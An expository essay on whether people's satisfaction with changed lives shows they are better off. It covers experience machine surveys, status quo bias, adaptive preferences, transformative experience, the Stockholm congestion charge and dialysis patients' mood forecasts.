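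According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. This version of the argument is weaker the more plausible the competing explanations are, and since 2010 several philosophers have used surveys to test those explanations.

### Already in the machine

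If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should want to leave when they learn that they are already in one. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and Felipe de Brigard (2010) tested it on American students in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*. The students imagined a stranger telling them that someone had plugged them into a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a simulation. They could go back to their real life, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased. The three main conditions, with 24 students in each, differed in what De Brigard told them about the life outside.

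| Life outside the machine | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| No description, except that it is nothing like the life they have known | 59% | 41% |

The first row is unsurprising because almost anyone would prefer an ordinary life to a prison cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that row's 13% as if it were the result of the whole experiment, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was.

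In the Monaco case, students who cared about reality had a reason to leave, and so did students who cared about pleasure, yet half stayed. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer whatever state they are already in. He still defends that reading and, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

With groups this small, the difference between 46% and 50% is a single student. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so comparing entering with leaving requires other people's surveys. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that by leaving, the students would also lose their friends and families. In Smith's own version, which stressed having to start again in reality, 71% stayed. So the students may have wanted to keep their relationships, and not simply whatever they already had.

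### Choosing for Boris

De Brigard had made the machine the status quo instead of reality, and Weijers wanted a choice in which neither was. In 2012 he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who received Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. In their written reasons, however, about a third of these 66 rejected something that the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine might break, and 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years.

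Another group read about Boris, a stranger who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked the students which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% of the 77 students chose the machine. He concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters to welfare.

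Much of the shift from 16% to 55% probably has little to do with the status quo. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 percentage points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions. In an earlier run in 2011, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when his past was evenly split, compared with 48% of 93 when he had only been offered a place. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

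Weijers also changed the question from one about preference to one about welfare. Nozick had asked people whether they would plug in, but Weijers asked what was best for Boris. A student could, without contradiction, refuse the machine herself and think that Boris would be better off in it.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that the Boris case isn't a fair test of hedonism, because life in the machine would be so much more enjoyable than his real life. Someone who thinks pleasure and reality are both good for people could still choose the machine for Boris if she thinks pleasure counts for more. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would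 be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a mistake that severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because indifferent people should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a better objection. They think moral considerations influence such comparisons, since a person living in reality can do some good, and people may count that in the life's favour even when the instructions rule it out. The study also can't show how much happiness people would give up for reality, since choosing reality in Rowland's version didn't require giving up any.

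Small changes in the equipment also affect people's answers. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept a machine but 53% would accept a pill. A pill may sound less alarming, and it also leaves people in the same world as everyone else, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are indifferent to reality.

Philosophical training doesn't seem to help people much in accepting the scenario as described. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

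### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a general way to check for the bias that de Brigard suspected. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Some of the customers had much more reliable service than others. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose what the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, the figures were 58.3% and 5.8%.

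Bostrom and Ord's test applies when someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. They ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. Someone who opposes making people more intelligent, for instance, will usually oppose making them less intelligent too. She then has to believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Very few levels can have that property, so Bostrom and Ord think she should explain why this is one of them. If she can't, they suspect status quo bias.

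In the case of the machine, the quantity is how much of a person's life rests on illusion. Someone who refuses to plug in doesn't want more of it. Suppose she could also have less, by finding out that some of her friends only pretend to like her paintings. If she would want to know, she passes the test, because she thinks less illusion is always better and isn't favoring the present level. If she would rather not know, she has to explain why her current mixture of truth and illusion is the right one. She might say that a few kind lies do her little harm but a wholly false life would take everything from her, which isn't obviously a bad answer.

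De Brigard's experiment instead changed which life people start from. Suppose someone would refuse to swap her real life for a particular life in the machine, but would also refuse the reverse swap if she had started in the machine. Her ranking of the two lives then depends on which one she already has, so she can't be reporting which is better regardless of where she starts. The surveys don't show that anyone is like this, because nobody in them answered both questions and the questions involved different machine lives. Nozick's machine offers whatever experiences a person wants, whereas de Brigard's had given the students only the ordinary lives they had lived so far.

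Bostrom and Ord accept that some people can meet the challenge by showing that the drawbacks of changing over might outweigh the benefits, or that the change might be too risky. The change might also turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was before. Nozick had something like this in mind when he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and swapping one's whole life for a simulation is a very large change.

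### Attachment to an actual life

Status quo bias is by definition inappropriate, so preferring what one already has isn't a bias if there is a good reason for it. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational. They set this explanation aside because they are interested in ethics rather than prudence, and someone judging what would be best overall can't just report what she likes. But the experience machine raises a question of prudence, about what is good for one person, so the explanation is harder to set aside there.

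Attachment is also a better reason for keeping a life than for keeping a mug. A woman who loves her husband can refuse to exchange him for a kinder and funnier man without believing that he is the best available. Someone can refuse a more enjoyable life in the same way, because she is attached to the particular people and half-finished work in her own. To call this a mistake, a critic would have to show that she should care only about how good things are, and not about which things they are.

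A later survey suggests that such attachments explain much of people's reluctance to enter the machine. Weijers asked 140 American adults whether accepting a place in a machine would be best for them, telling them to ignore the effects on their family and friends, and 42% said they should accept. The share rose to 68% among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach. The outside world was equally real in both versions, but the people they knew were no longer in it in the second.

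If people refuse to enter the experience machine for their families' sake, their refusal supports Nozick's broader claim that people care about more than experience, but not his emphasis on contact with reality. Once inside, they would not miss their real families, because the machine would give them convincing copies and they would have forgotten the change, so they aren't refusing only to spare themselves grief. But the same attachments can also be a reason to stay in the machine, as they were for De Brigard's students, who imagined that the life they had actually lived was the simulated one.

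### What the theories make of a refusal

Turning down an imagined life is good evidence that a person would rather keep the one she has. It is weaker evidence that she would rank the imagined life lower if she were choosing between the two without already living either, and weaker still that she would be badly off in it. She may refuse because of her attachments or because she distrusts the description, and neither reason is a judgement about how well someone in that life would fare.

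A hedonist can accept all the survey results by saying that people who refuse the machine want something other than their own good, or are wrong about what their own good is. She has more trouble with an example Nozick added in 1989. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life in which friends secretly sneer at her work and her husband secretly has affairs. These parents are thinking about what is good for the child, so the hedonist can't say that they want something else more. She has to say that they are mistaken about the child's good, and that most of the people who answered Rowland's question about Boris are mistaken too.

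A desire theorist can say that the machine is bad for anyone who wants to live in reality, even if she never finds out that she doesn't. But this theorist also has to say that the machine could be good for someone without that desire, which an objective list theorist can deny. By 1989 Nozick held that contact with reality is important whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it is important. On that view, the 13 students in Weijers's survey who would have plugged in were missing something good, though a desire theorist could say they may have been right about their own lives. Counting refusals can't settle this disagreement, because both theorists expect most people to refuse and disagree only about the people who accept.

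## People who are glad afterwards because they have changed

In his novel *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley imagined a society of people who accept what most outsiders would refuse. The state grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the Alphas at the top to the Epsilons, who do the dullest work. Technicians starve the Epsilon embryos of oxygen to keep them stupid. Nurses play recordings to sleeping children, including one that teaches Betas to be glad they are Betas. Adults have secure jobs and plenty of sex, stay youthful until they die at about sixty, and take a drug called soma on bad days. Nearly all of them approve of their society. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, explains that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

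Most readers think something has gone badly wrong. But the citizens have lived in this society and the readers haven't, so perhaps the citizens' own judgement of how well off they are should be final. If it is, a government could make people well off simply by changing what they want. If it isn't, someone has to say when a later judgement counts. Otherwise, critics could dismiss the satisfaction of anyone whose life they dislike.

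A hedonist will think the citizens are doing well if they are as happy as they appear. A desire theorist who counts every desire will agree, because the state creates desires and then satisfies them. The same reasoning commits her to welcoming Parfit's addictive drug. An objective list theorist will say that the citizens lack knowledge, lasting love and the development of their abilities, and that their contentment doesn't make up for this. Even a hedonist can hold that the technicians harm an Epsilon, if he would have been happier with an undamaged brain. His being glad to be an Epsilon doesn't rule this out, because he has never compared the two lives.

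### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). According to Howard's summary in *Transforming Others* (2015), a person forms such a preference when her feasible options shrink and, without being aware of it, she comes to prefer something she can still have over things now out of reach. Elster objects to how the preference formed, because the fox decided the grapes were sour without tasting them, even if he was right.

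Elster contrasted the fox with someone who adjusts on purpose. A pianist who injures her hand might decide to put her energy into teaching and learn to love it. Unlike the fox, who belittles the grapes he can't reach, she comes to value what she has more highly, and she doesn't need to believe anything false about concert playing.

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen argued that someone with few opportunities and little hope may adjust to severe deprivation and learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of her happiness or desires will understate how badly off she is. One of his examples is a survey of health at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Widows were a particularly deprived group, and it is hard to believe that they were that much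 healthier. The survey doesn't show why so few of them reported poor health. A widow might have got used to feeling ill, or she might have known she was ill and thought it pointless to complain.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about health and their rights, they became much less satisfied. If their satisfaction had been an accurate measure of their welfare, the programme would have harmed them just by informing them. But part of the change was surely the correction of false beliefs. This makes the case less like the fox's than it first looks, because not knowing that your water causes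 disease is different from talking yourself out of wanting clean water.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a preference adaptive. Howard notes that Nussbaum applies the term only when people end up preferring something worse, while others apply it to any preference formed under oppression. On Nussbaum's definition, a critic has to know that an option is worse before she can call the preference for it adaptive, so she can't use the label to prove that the option is worse. Elster's definition avoids this problem, but a preference that he counts as adaptive may be for something good.

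In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader objects that outsiders apply the label "adaptive preference" too freely, and so treat deprived people as unable to judge their own lives. Suppose a woman eats after her husband and sons and gets less than they do. She may be protecting her standing in the family, on which her security in old age depends, and might eat more if she would lose nothing by it. In that case she has made a reasonable choice among bad options, and an aid worker would be wrong to conclude that she has come to think she deserves less.

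Khader keeps the idea but reserves it for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that one would expect to change in better conditions. She also wants aid workers to treat the judgment that someone has such a preference as a suspicion, and to discuss it with the person before acting on it. Her objection is persuasive about the woman who eats last, whose choice was never good evidence that she liked the arrangement. It helps less with Huxley's Epsilons, who have no hidden dissatisfaction for a listener to discover.

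### Glad, reasonable and still no guide

Critics of adaptive preferences look for some distortion in how a person became content. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that later gladness can be a bad guide even when nothing has distorted it. She counts a person as glad of a choice if they prefer what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whether or not they feel happy.

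People often decide by predicting what they will be glad of. Harman works on a paper instead of going to a film because she knows that tomorrow she will be glad she did, and this looks like good reasoning. She suggests it relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and won't then be worse informed or a worse judge of value.

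Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If someone knows that tomorrow she will reasonably think rain is likely, and will have lost no evidence by then, she may as well think so today. Her future self is like an expert on the same question. Harman argues that preferences are different because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, while what it is reasonable to prefer can change when a person comes to love someone.

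Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. The girl knows it would make her education much harder and probably leave her with a less fulfilling working life. She also knows she would love the child and be glad to have had him. She reasons that if she conceives now she will be glad she did, so she should conceive now.

The prediction that she will be glad is correct. Her gladness would also be reasonable and wouldn't depend on false beliefs. She could admit years later that if she had waited, her life would have gone better and she would have loved another child just as much, yet still prefer what happened because she loves the child she has. At fourteen, though, she doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason. She can only compare the two lives, and the one in which she waits is better.

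If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad about that instead, so her reasoning supports both options, as it did in Parfit's choice between *King Lear* and the party. Harman also denies that being glad either way means she can't go wrong, because an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that her life will go much better if she waits.

Parfit's remedy of comparing *how* glad a person would be in each case wouldn't help here either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. If she had a fifth, she and the other four would all be considerably worse off. But once the child existed, she would find the thought of life without him unbearable, whereas if she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad to have been sensible. Comparing the strength of the two feelings would favour the choice she knows to be worse.

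A critic might reply that the fourteen-year-old mother's preference is for something better, since her actual child is better off existing, or at least would have had no life if she had waited. Harman therefore relies on another case for her strongest claim, that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. Parents decide not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, and twenty years later they are glad, because they love the adult he has become and deafness has shaped him. Harman thinks they should have chosen the implant but are reasonable to be glad they didn't. This depends on her view that deafness is considerably worse for a person than hearing, which Howard and many deaf people dispute. Even if they are right, the mother's case is enough to refute Reflection for Desires.

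Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a reason to make it. For example, she will be glad she worked on her paper because working on it is better, so her gladness is a sign that she should work on it. Gladness is not such a sign when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from her being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

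Love and identity affect almost every judgement people make about the history that produced them. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad of her life, and of everything that led to it, without thinking that the war was for the best. Similarly, the inhabitants of an excellent society would probably be glad it came about, even if a different history would have been much better for people, because their children, friends and characters all depend on it.

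### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Huxley's citizens didn't choose their conditioning, so they are more like a child whose parents decide for her. Howard tells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family who explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of that sort of thing. The father could have correctly predicted that his son would be grateful.

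Howard mentions Rawls's objection to justifying an act in this way. A psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Rawls thought it irrelevant that she would later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist could explain her gladness only by saying that he had treated her, which doesn't justify what he did.

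Howard thinks Rawls reached his conclusion too quickly, because every value has some cause. A child who resents piano lessons may love music at thirty only because of them, but that love is still a good reason to be grateful. Howard proposes predicting how the person would feel under each option, and whether each attitude would be reasonable. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son will be glad, but perhaps only because he has had to make the best of a narrower life. If the father leaves him alone, the son will also be glad, and nobody will have reason to suspect his gladness, so the comparison favours leaving him alone. For the deaf baby, Howard expects reasonable gladness either way, and the parents therefore have to decide on other grounds.

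The same comparison counts against Huxley's rulers. They condition their citizens to narrow their lives, so they can't deny that they are doing so, and a child they didn't condition would probably be glad they hadn't.

A weakness of Howard's method is that it only works if people can agree on what narrows a life. Almost any serious upbringing closes off some possibilities, and intensive musical training closes off many. Howard argues that the deaf child's mother can reasonably believe that deafness makes some goals harder to reach but not impossible. Harman would say that it limits the child's life in important ways. Elster's definition was supposed to let people criticise how a preference formed without deciding which life is better, but here they seem to need to decide part of that question before they can apply the definition.

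### Experiences that can't be previewed

All of these arguments assume that someone can predict what the later life will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks this is often impossible for life's largest choices. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), a summary of her 2014 book on the subject, Paul imagines Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. The person has asked around, and every vampire she has met loves it. A friend who used to be revolted by the idea of drinking blood now tells her that she will be very happy, but that she can't understand what is good about being a vampire until she has become one.

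Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if a person can only learn what it is like by having it, as with seeing colour for the first time. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or how she understands herself. A transformative experience is both. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Someone who wants to decide by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child lacks information she needs about life with one, and she doesn't know what she will care about once the child is born.

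In her book, Paul suggests deciding whether to have children by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. Curiosity is a sensible reason to try something, but a person can be curious about a life that would be bad for them.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's reply that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Others point out that people can partly picture it from experiences such as babysitting and going without sleep. Nomy Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations. She adds that people who overrate their imaginations ignore helpful testimony, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative's account of what depression is like.

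These replies work better for parenthood than for gaining a new sense or becoming a vampire. Statistics about other people also help only up to a point. In an example the entry takes from Sarah Moss, half of the people who give birth might describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural would. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't simply apply the 50% figure to herself. Someone considering a transformative experience may not know which of her traits put her in an unusual group.

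Paul's vampires also raise a problem that better imagination wouldn't solve. They know what being a vampire is like and humans don't, which is a reason to trust them, but Dracula's bite may also have changed what they want. They will recommend becoming a vampire if it is wonderful, and just as warmly if it is dreadful but gives people a taste for it. Their unanimity is about equally likely either way, so by itself it should hardly change anyone's mind.

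### Which self should count

If a person's values are going to change, she needs a rule for deciding which values to use. She could use only her present ones, but Parfit thought this was hard to reconcile with the authority that future reasons seem to have. Someone who knows that she will care about her health at sixty has a reason to look after it at thirty, even if she doesn't care about it yet. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

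Past preferences seem to have much less authority. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered someone who wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. Many desires are conditional on our continuing to have them. A child who wants to go to the circus next week wants to go only if she still feels like it then. But the would-be poet wanted to write poetry whatever he came to want later, and it still seems strange to say that he must now write poems to satisfy his younger self.

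Parfit had given a harder case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), a paper on the idea that personal identity has degrees, so that one can speak of a person's earlier and later selves. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does ask her. She may feel that the young man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her from it. Many people would side with the young man, but his ideals were about justice for other people. If he had instead committed his later self to writing poetry, his wife would have much less reason to hold him to it.

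The philosopher Richard Pettigrew became interested in this problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of selves who disagree, and decide using a weighted average of their values.

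Suppose Nadia is twenty-five and choosing between three careers. She cares most about political change, but expects to care more about money and stability by forty-five, whichever career she chooses. Her present self and her later self each score the careers out of ten.

| | Campaign organiser | Legal aid lawyer | Corporate lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia at 25 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Nadia at 45 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
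| Average with equal weights | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |

Her present preferences favour organising and her later ones favour corporate law. With equal weights she should become a legal aid lawyer, which neither self ranks first. If her present self gets a share *w* of the weight, organising scores 2 + 8*w*, legal aid 6 + *w* and corporate law 9 − 8*w*. Legal aid scores highest only when *w* is between about 0.33 and 0.57. With more weight on her present self she should be an organiser, and with less she should go into corporate law.

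So the recommendation depends on weights that have to come from somewhere other than the averaging. We might weight each self by how long she would live with the choice, but that ignores how much each self's values deserve respect. The method also requires scoring both selves on a common scale. If Nadia at forty-five were more enthusiastic about everything, we would need some way to adjust her scores for that.

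Nadia's values will change whatever she does. In harder cases, the choice determines what the person will later value. The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would rather be single if she married and would rather be married if she stayed single. He sets aside changes over time and asks only how to compare two possible lives in which she has different attitudes.

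In one of his examples, a person living life A would score A at 0 and B at −2. Living life B, she would score A at 8 and B at 6. A positive score means she favours a life, and zero means she is indifferent to it. She would therefore prefer A whichever life she led, but she would be indifferent to A while living it and would favour B while living it. Bykvist thinks B is better for her. He thinks people should compare how much she would favour each life *if she were leading it*, here 0 for A and 6 for B, because what she would think of a life she never leads is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie (2007) broadly agrees with this solution in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*.

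The person in the example would prefer A whether she had A or B, and would still be worse off with A, so a consistent preference is less important than it seems. Regret doesn't obviously change that, because Bykvist's scores are for a life as a whole, and B's score of 6 already includes the effect of any sadness about missing A.

However, the rule could have an alarming result when applied to *Brave New World*. Suppose the same embryo could grow up conditioned or unconditioned, with these scores.

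| | Score for the conditioned life | Score for the unconditioned life |
|---|---|---|
| If she is conditioned | 9 | −6 |
| If she is unconditioned | −8 | 5 |

Bykvist's rule compares the 9 with the 5, so the conditioned life comes out better. The unconditioned woman's horror, like that of Huxley's readers, doesn't count because she isn't the one living that life. Bykvist assumes from the start that the attitudes in his model are "laundered" to include only those that are rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic. He can therefore reply that a want isn't autonomous if a nurse instilled it by playing messages to a sleeping child. But then someone has to decide whose attitudes to trust before his rule can compare the two selves.

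### Telling learning from manufacture

Policymakers face a milder version of the problem when they nudge people, for example by making one option the default. A natural test of whether a nudge was legitimate is whether the people it affected think so afterwards. But Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Pettigrew takes up this worry in a paper on the test. He wants to replace it with a test based on his account of averaging over selves, which would at least give the earlier values some weight. A nudge could still pass the new test by making the person's later self enthusiastic enough, unless there is a limit on how strongly one self's feelings can count.

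Elster suggested checking whether the change is reversible. Suppose a woman from the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she would prefer the country again as soon as she moved home, her preferences are just following her surroundings. If she would still prefer the city after living in both, she has probably learned something about the two. This test works reasonably well for habits but fails for the Epsilons, whose contentment is permanent because their brain damage is permanent. It could also wrongly count against someone who learned to enjoy something and then forgot what it was like.

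Another check is to tell people how they came to have their preferences and see whether they keep them. A man who learns that he likes a politician only because of a false rumour will often change his mind. But this check can fail if people have also been conditioned to be comfortable with their conditioning, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Lenina says that she is glad she isn't an Epsilon, and her companion Henry answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. They both know where their preferences came from, and it doesn't bother them.

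Another check is to ask for reasons that would make sense to someone who hadn't changed. The grown-up piano student can play a piece, point out what she hears in it, and perhaps get a sceptical friend to hear it too. Rawls's patient may be able to say little more than that she now believes something else. This is probably the best check for a single person, but it is unfair to anyone whose experience is hard to put into words, and Paul thinks many of the most important experiences are like that. It also favours articulate people, including clever converts to terrible causes.

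Henry's remark suggests also testing whether people's approval depends on how good their lives are. Someone who has learned to like wine will still send back a bottle that has turned to vinegar. But Huxley's citizens are equally glad in every caste, including the one whose members the state has deliberately brain-damaged, so we can infer almost nothing from their gladness about how well their lives are going. The test requires comparing people in different conditions, some of whose lives are clearly better or worse by a standard other than approval. Pain, disease and early death are adequate measures for many purposes, although a critic can always object to them. Huxley's readers can compare five castes and a reservation outside the World State, but an observer whose whole society had gone through the same change would have nobody to compare.

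## Reforms, illness and social media judged before and after

Researchers can sometimes compare people's opinions of a change before and after it happens, and compare both with a measurement that doesn't depend on approval. They could do this in Stockholm, where most residents opposed a road charge until they had lived with it.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of its centre on weekdays. Each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, up to €6 a day, according to the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014). The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got one. Opponents, confident of winning,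 called for a referendum. The trial ended in July 2006, and in September 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It returned permanently in 2007.

In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the congestion charge.

| Survey | Situation | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
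| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent for a few months | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge well established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

The percentages exclude people who answered "don't know". The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the surrounding county, so the change of sample explains a little of the jump after 2006.

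Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about 22% during charged hours and stayed down, and congestion fell by 30–50%. The charge did what its designers wanted, but a fall in traffic doesn't by itself show that welfare rose. On economists' standard analysis, the average driver loses from a congestion charge, because the time she saves is worth less to her than the money she pays. People are better off only if the government spends the revenue on something they value.

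Approval didn't closely follow these gains and losses. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% at its lowest to 53% in 2011. People living inside the charging zone paid more on average than people outside it and saved less time, yet the city voted yes. Some neighbouring municipalities also held unofficial votes, but only where polls already showed opposition, so the majority against the charge in the combined count means little.

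### Learning, familiarity and framing

The obvious explanation for the change of opinion is that people learned the charge worked. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) took this view in *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006*, calling the visible improvement in travel times "pivotal".

Eliasson's later analysis of the surveys counts against the idea that people came to support the charge because they discovered it worked. The share who thought it reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion.

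They may have learned that it did little harm. Before the trial, people expected packed trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and these mostly didn't happen. Drivers also misjudged how they would adapt. Their answers before and during the trial implied a 5–10% cut in their car trips across the boundary, but private trips fell by about 30%. Drivers had not noticed roughly three-quarters of the reduction in their own trips. Eliasson accepts that relief made some people more positive, but doubts that it explains such a large and lasting rise, which also occurred among people without cars.

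Familiarity could explain a rise in every group, since people with a status quo bias would oppose a new charge and later oppose abolishing it. In an earlier comparison of Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, Eliasson and a colleague found that the only factor that could explain Stockholm's greater support was that its residents already had a charge. That finding fits either learning or familiarity. But the timing of the referendum does not fit easily with a simple status quo explanation. By September the charge had been off for weeks, and traffic had "almost rebounded", as Eliasson recalled in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Voters were living without the charge again, and they chose to bring it back by about the same margin as in the April survey.

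Eliasson prefers a third explanation, that people came to see the charge as a different kind of policy. Most people have no settled opinion about the efficient use of road space, so they judge a congestion charge by how it resembles things they do have opinions about, such as taxes or the environment. Before the trial, both sides made the charge a moral question. Some of the arguments for it seemed to imply that driving was wrong, and support fell furthest among car owners who didn't expect to pay. After the referendum, the centre-right parties adopted the charge and set the revenue aside for a new motorway, and it became a fairly routine way to raise money and manage traffic.

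Some people may also have been judging different things in 2005 and 2007. In 2005 the charge went against a promise, and opponents complained most about its lack of democratic legitimacy. By 2007 the city had voted for it. A resident could have opposed the charge before the vote and supported it afterwards without changing her mind about traffic, money or her own convenience. In that case, her two answers would not show whether she had made a bad prediction.

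Asking people why they changed their minds doesn't help much, because many don't remember changing them. The share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006.

*Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, contrasts the city with Edinburgh, where voters rejected a charge before trying one. But Gothenburg's voters rejected their city's charge in a consultative referendum even after it was introduced in 2013. Stockholm is good evidence that majority opposition can disappear within a year or two, though much weaker evidence that people who oppose a reform will usually come to support it, or that they are better off when they do.

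### Healthy people's predictions about illness

The Stockholm surveys asked people how they would vote, which depends on much more than how they expected to feel. Psychologists have studied predictions about feelings directly, in research called affective forecasting. They have regularly found that people underestimate how quickly they get used to both good and bad events.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested this with people whose kidneys had failed. A machine filters these patients' blood for about three hours, three times a week, and they have to follow a strict diet and drink very little. Earlier research had found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life well above what healthy people expected, but the patients might have been pretending to feel better than they did or remembering only their better moments.

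To avoid this problem, the researchers gave palmtop computers to 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the device beeped at random moments every hour and a half or two hours and asked how the person had been feeling just before, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards everyone read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood if they were that patient. The patients also estimated their mood if they had never been ill.

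| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The healthy people expected to feel bad more than good, but the patients felt good on average, and almost as good as the healthy people did. The patients hadn't overstated their mood, since their own estimates closely matched the measurements. The healthy people slightly underestimated even their own mood, which may have made their guesses about the patients gloomier.

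The patients were also wrong in thinking they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, since healthy people actually averaged 0.83. They had adapted to dialysis more than they realised. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the joy of *becoming* healthy, which would soon fade. So a person can judge her present life accurately and still misjudge how it compares with the alternative.

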